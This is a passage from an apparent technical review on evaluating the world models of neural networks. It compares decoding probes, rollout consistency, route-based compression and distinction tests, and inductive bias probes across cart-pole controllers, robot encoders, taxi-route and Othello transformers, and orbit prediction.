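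A decoding score can completely miss errors in predicted hidden states. In one demonstration with the cart and pole, the hidden state was an exact copy of the true state, and a planner predicted the future with the real simulator plus noise. As the noise increased, LRC and reward fell, but the decoder's R² stayed at 1 because it was computed only on hidden states that encode real observations. Applying the same decoder to the predicted hidden states does reveal the errors. For all three trained systems with video input, the decoded predictions drifted from the true path within 30 steps.

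LRC doesn't predict reward perfectly either. In another version of the demonstration, with exact predictions but a noisy encoder, LRC collapsed even though decoding remained good and reward could stay high. LRC also can't replace decoding, because a network that discards most of the state may easily predict the rest.

For the trained systems with video input, the velocity errors on the cart and pole were 9.5% of the shuffled-target control's for DreamerV3, 11.5% for TD-MPC2 and 10.2% for LeWM. These are almost the same, but LRC at ten steps was 64%, 30% and 97%. The next table adds reward, for systems that received either the true state or one video frame plus the true velocities:

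| System and input | Velocity error (%) | LRC, 10 steps (%) | LRC, 30 steps (%) | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3, true state | 2.3 | 95.2 | 81.9 | 871 |
| TD-MPC2, true state | 1.2 | 97.4 | 83.4 | 878 |
| LeWM, true state | 0.7 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 757 |
| TD-MPC2, frame and velocities | 1.8 | 79.5 | 5.0 | 865 |
| LeWM, frame and velocities | 1.3 | 99.3 | 94.4 | 195 |

The last two rows have similar decoding errors but opposite outcomes. TD-MPC2's predictions are nearly worthless after 30 steps, but it earns almost as much reward as with the true state. Its controller was trained on rewards and may not need accurate long-range predictions. LeWM predicts far better but fails, probably because its planner depends entirely on the predictions and swinging up the pole takes longer than 30 steps. Neither decoding error nor LRC can rank systems that choose their actions so differently.

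Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider present their results as counterexamples from deliberately simple environments. The counterexamples disprove the assumption that good control implies an accurate world model, but they don't show how often good control occurs without one.

### Predicting how well a robot will perform

Decoding predicts performance better when only the hidden states differ. In *Capturing Visual Environment Structure Correlates with Control Performance* (ICLR 2026), Dong, Tokmakov and colleagues compared nine pretrained image encoders, which are networks that turn a camera image into features for a robot's controller. They trained the same kind of controller on each encoder, with 50 demonstrations per task, and measured how often it succeeded in simulation.

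Separately, they trained linear decoders to predict the simulator's state from each encoder's features. The state included each object's position, orientation, size and material, the lighting, and the position of the robot's joints and gripper. They gave the decoder a box marking each object in the image to indicate which one to describe. The table shows how strongly the controller's success rate correlates with the decoding score and with two alternative metrics: the success of a controller trained on only five demonstrations per task, and how well the encoder's features separate an image into objects.

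| Simulated environment | State decoding | Five demonstrations | Separating objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaWorld | 0.69 | 0.65 | −0.27 |
| RoboCasa | 0.76 | 0.24 | 0.53 |
| SimplerEnv, Google robot | 0.87 | 0.62 | −0.48 |
| SimplerEnv, WidowX robot | 0.69 | −0.13 | 0.05 |
| Average | 0.75 | 0.35 | −0.04 |

State decoding had the highest correlation in all four environments. Dong and colleagues also tested five of the encoders on two tasks with a real robot arm, and the arm's success rate had a similar correlation with decoding scores from the simulator.

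These correlations are uncertain because they come from nine encoders. The 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.69 runs from about 0.05 to 0.93. Four positive results in a row are harder to attribute to chance than one, even though they all use the same encoders.

A correlation across encoders doesn't show that any particular controller uses the decoded state. Encoders that make the state easy to decode may help the controller for another reason, such as having features that are easier to learn from. General encoder quality alone doesn't convincingly explain the correlation, because accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image-classification test, had an average correlation of −0.02 with success. The decoding score also includes quantities that may not matter for a task. In MetaWorld, the score for material alone poorly predicted which encoder would do best, while the score for object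 size alone predicted it slightly better than the full score did.

A network's score also depends on which other networks it is compared with. For each quantity, Dong and colleagues gave the worst encoder a 0 and the best a 1, then averaged over quantities. Suppose three encoders decode a gripper's position with errors of 2, 3 and 4 cm. If the score is linear in the error, the middle encoder gets 0.5. Adding a fourth encoder with an error of 12 cm raises the middle encoder's score to 0.9, although its error is still 3 cm. The score helps choose among candidates, but it doesn't show whether the best one is good enough.

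A training experiment comes closer to testing cause and effect. Dong and colleagues trained five encoders together with their controllers in MetaWorld, with and without an extra loss for predicting the state. The extra loss raised all five success rates by 3 to 7 percentage points. This supports the idea that encoding the state helps, but it doesn't prove that the controllers use the state information in the features, because training on the true states might improve the encoders in other ways.

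### Judging a model by its routes

Another approach tests whether a network behaves as if it tracked the environment's state, without examining its hidden states. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced two such tests and applied them to the networks trained on Manhattan taxi routes.

Checking only whether a model's predicted next step is legal can give a high score to a model that doesn't track the state. In a game where players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, every column is a legal choice until it is full. A model that picks columns at random, without using any information about the board, therefore predicts a legal move in more than 99% of states.

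Longer continuations are more revealing. On the five-by-five grid, a walker in the middle row and a walker one row higher can both go north, so the next step doesn't distinguish them. Two steps north are legal only for the first walker. Vafa and colleagues use the shortest such continuations for two tests:

- *Compression* takes two routes that end at the same place with the same destination. Whatever the network accepts after one, it should accept after the other.
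- *Distinction* takes two routes that end in different states. The network should accept the continuations that are legal after only one of them, and only after that one.

A network "accepts" a continuation if it gives every step a probability above 1%. The table compares these tests with a linear decoder for the current intersection. Each network was trained on shortest routes, shortest routes with simulated traffic, or random walks through the streets. The last column shows the share of complete routes that stay legal when each step has a 10% chance of a random detour.

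| Training routes | Next step legal | Decoder | Compression | Distinction (precision / recall) | Routes with detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (random weights) | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 | – |
| Shortest | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 / 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Shortest, with traffic | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 / 0.24 | 0.03 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 / 1.00 | 1.00 |

Vafa and colleagues conclude that a network can have an incoherent map even when the decoder finds the right intersection more than 90% of the time. The detour results support this conclusion, since a network with a decoding score of 0.91 completes 99% of its routes when there are no detours but only 8% when there are.

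The decoder also ranks the random-walk network first, so the two approaches disagree mainly about how good the other networks are. The 0.91 score was measured on ordinary routes, while detours take the network to places and situations that its training routes rarely covered. Testing the decoder on routes with detours would show whether the network still tracks its position there.

Beckmann and colleagues reply that the network represents the map well but sometimes tracks its position on it incorrectly. This would also explain the compression failures, because if the network has the wrong position after one of two routes to the same place, it will accept different continuations for the two routes.

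The compression test is also so strict that small errors produce low scores. Vafa and colleagues sampled 30 continuations for each pair of routes, and a single disagreement counts as a failure. If the network's outputs for the two routes disagreed on 2.3% of continuations, independently of one another, it would pass only 0.977³⁰ = 50% of the time, which is the random-walk network's score. A disagreement rate of about 7% would give a score of 0.10. These rates are far from zero, but they suggest that the network more likely has a flawed map than no map.

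On Othello, the network trained on random games scored 0.98 for compression and 0.99 and 1.00 for distinction. The network trained on championship games scored 0.00 for compression, and almost all its games went wrong with 10% detours. Vafa and colleagues write that earlier measures had shown the two networks performing similarly. They were similar on legal moves but less so on decoding, where the best MLP decoder made more than five times as many errors on the championship network.

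These tests need only a model's outputs, so they also work when researchers can't access its activations. Vafa and colleagues gave GPT-4 puzzles about who sits in which seat. It solved every fully specified puzzle but scored 0.21 for compression.

### Judging a model by how it learns

The following year, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, proposed an *inductive bias probe*, which tests how a network handles a new task and, despite its name, involves no decoder. The experimenter gives every environment state a random label, 0 or 1, and trains the network further on 100 examples. If the network relies on states, it should give the same answer for any two inputs that lead to the same state. Repeating this with 100 sets of labels yields two scores. One measures how consistently the network gives the same answer to inputs with the same state, and the other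 measures how well it separates inputs with different states. A perfect network scores 1 on both.

Control tasks use similar random labels, but to catch decoders that can memorise them. Here, the labels test whether the network groups together move lists that lead to the same state, because only then can it generalise from a few labelled lists to the others.

Vafa and colleagues argue that the new test avoids two problems with decoders. Many different state descriptions may be decodable from the same hidden state, and decoding doesn't reveal which one the network uses. Decoding scores also depend on how the experimenter labels the state. In Othello, for example, they differed between black/white and mine/theirs labels. The new test depends only on whether two states are the same.

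It fails a basic check on Othello, however. The table compares networks that had learned to predict moves with networks that started the new task from random weights:

| Architecture | Same state: random start | Same state: pretrained | Different states: random start | Different states: pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.23 | 0.63 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| LSTM | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| Transformer | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.62 |
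| Mamba | 0.30 | 0.68 | 0.93 | 0.73 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.90 | 0.69 |

An untrained transformer does as well as the pretrained one on the first score and better on the second. Random labels for two different boards differ half the time, as do two coin flips, so a network that answers at random gets a perfect second score, the one for separating states. The first score is meant to detect random answers, but it doesn't explain the untrained transformer's results. The untrained transformer may group lists that contain the same moves in a different order, which often lead to the same board. Vafa and colleagues chose openings that all end on one board to prevent this shortcut, but the test also includes positions reached earlier in those openings.

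They divide the first score by 1 minus the second, and report that this ratio correlates strongly with performance on new tasks, such as working out which colour has more discs. A good metric should predict outside results like these. But the random start scores better than pretraining on the same ratio for four of the five architectures.

Pretraining lowers the second score in every row. Vafa and colleagues attribute this to the pretrained networks tending to treat different boards as the same when they have the same legal moves. When the researchers trained networks to output the board, the predicted board was often wrong but still had the right legal moves. On the five-by-five grid, a network that sorted positions only by their legal steps would put the 25 cells into nine groups, with all nine interior cells in one group.

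A network can score low on the inductive bias probe and still have a high decoding score. Its hidden state can contain both the exact cell and a strong signal for "north is legal", and the network may rely on the signal when it has to learn a new task from 100 examples. The inductive bias probe measures what the network relies on when it has little data, so it bears directly on how well the network will transfer to new tasks, which decoding doesn't because it measures only what information is available. But a low score on the inductive bias probe doesn't show that the network ignores the board when it plays, and the Othello edits show that a network can use it. The networks also differ, since those in the 2025 study made legal top predictions about 90% of the time, whereas the original Othello-GPT almost never made an illegal one.

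In their 2025 study, Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer to predict planetary orbits, which it did with an R² above 0.9999. They then trained it further to predict the gravitational force on each planet and searched for the formula that best described its predictions. They got a different, nonsensical formula for each of five samples of solar systems. The same search recovered Newton's law every time from the predictions of a reference model that was given the true masses, positions and velocities.

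That reference had an advantage, because a light planet's mass hardly affects its orbit, so a network can't infer the mass from positions alone. Vafa and colleagues repeated the experiment with pairs of bodies of similar mass, whose motion reveals both masses, and the formula was still wrong. A low ceiling therefore doesn't fully explain the result. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) accepts that the forces failed to emerge and treats the reason as an open question. A network may not need forces to predict positions, since Kepler predicted the planets' positions from ellipses decades before Newton explained the ellipses by gravity.
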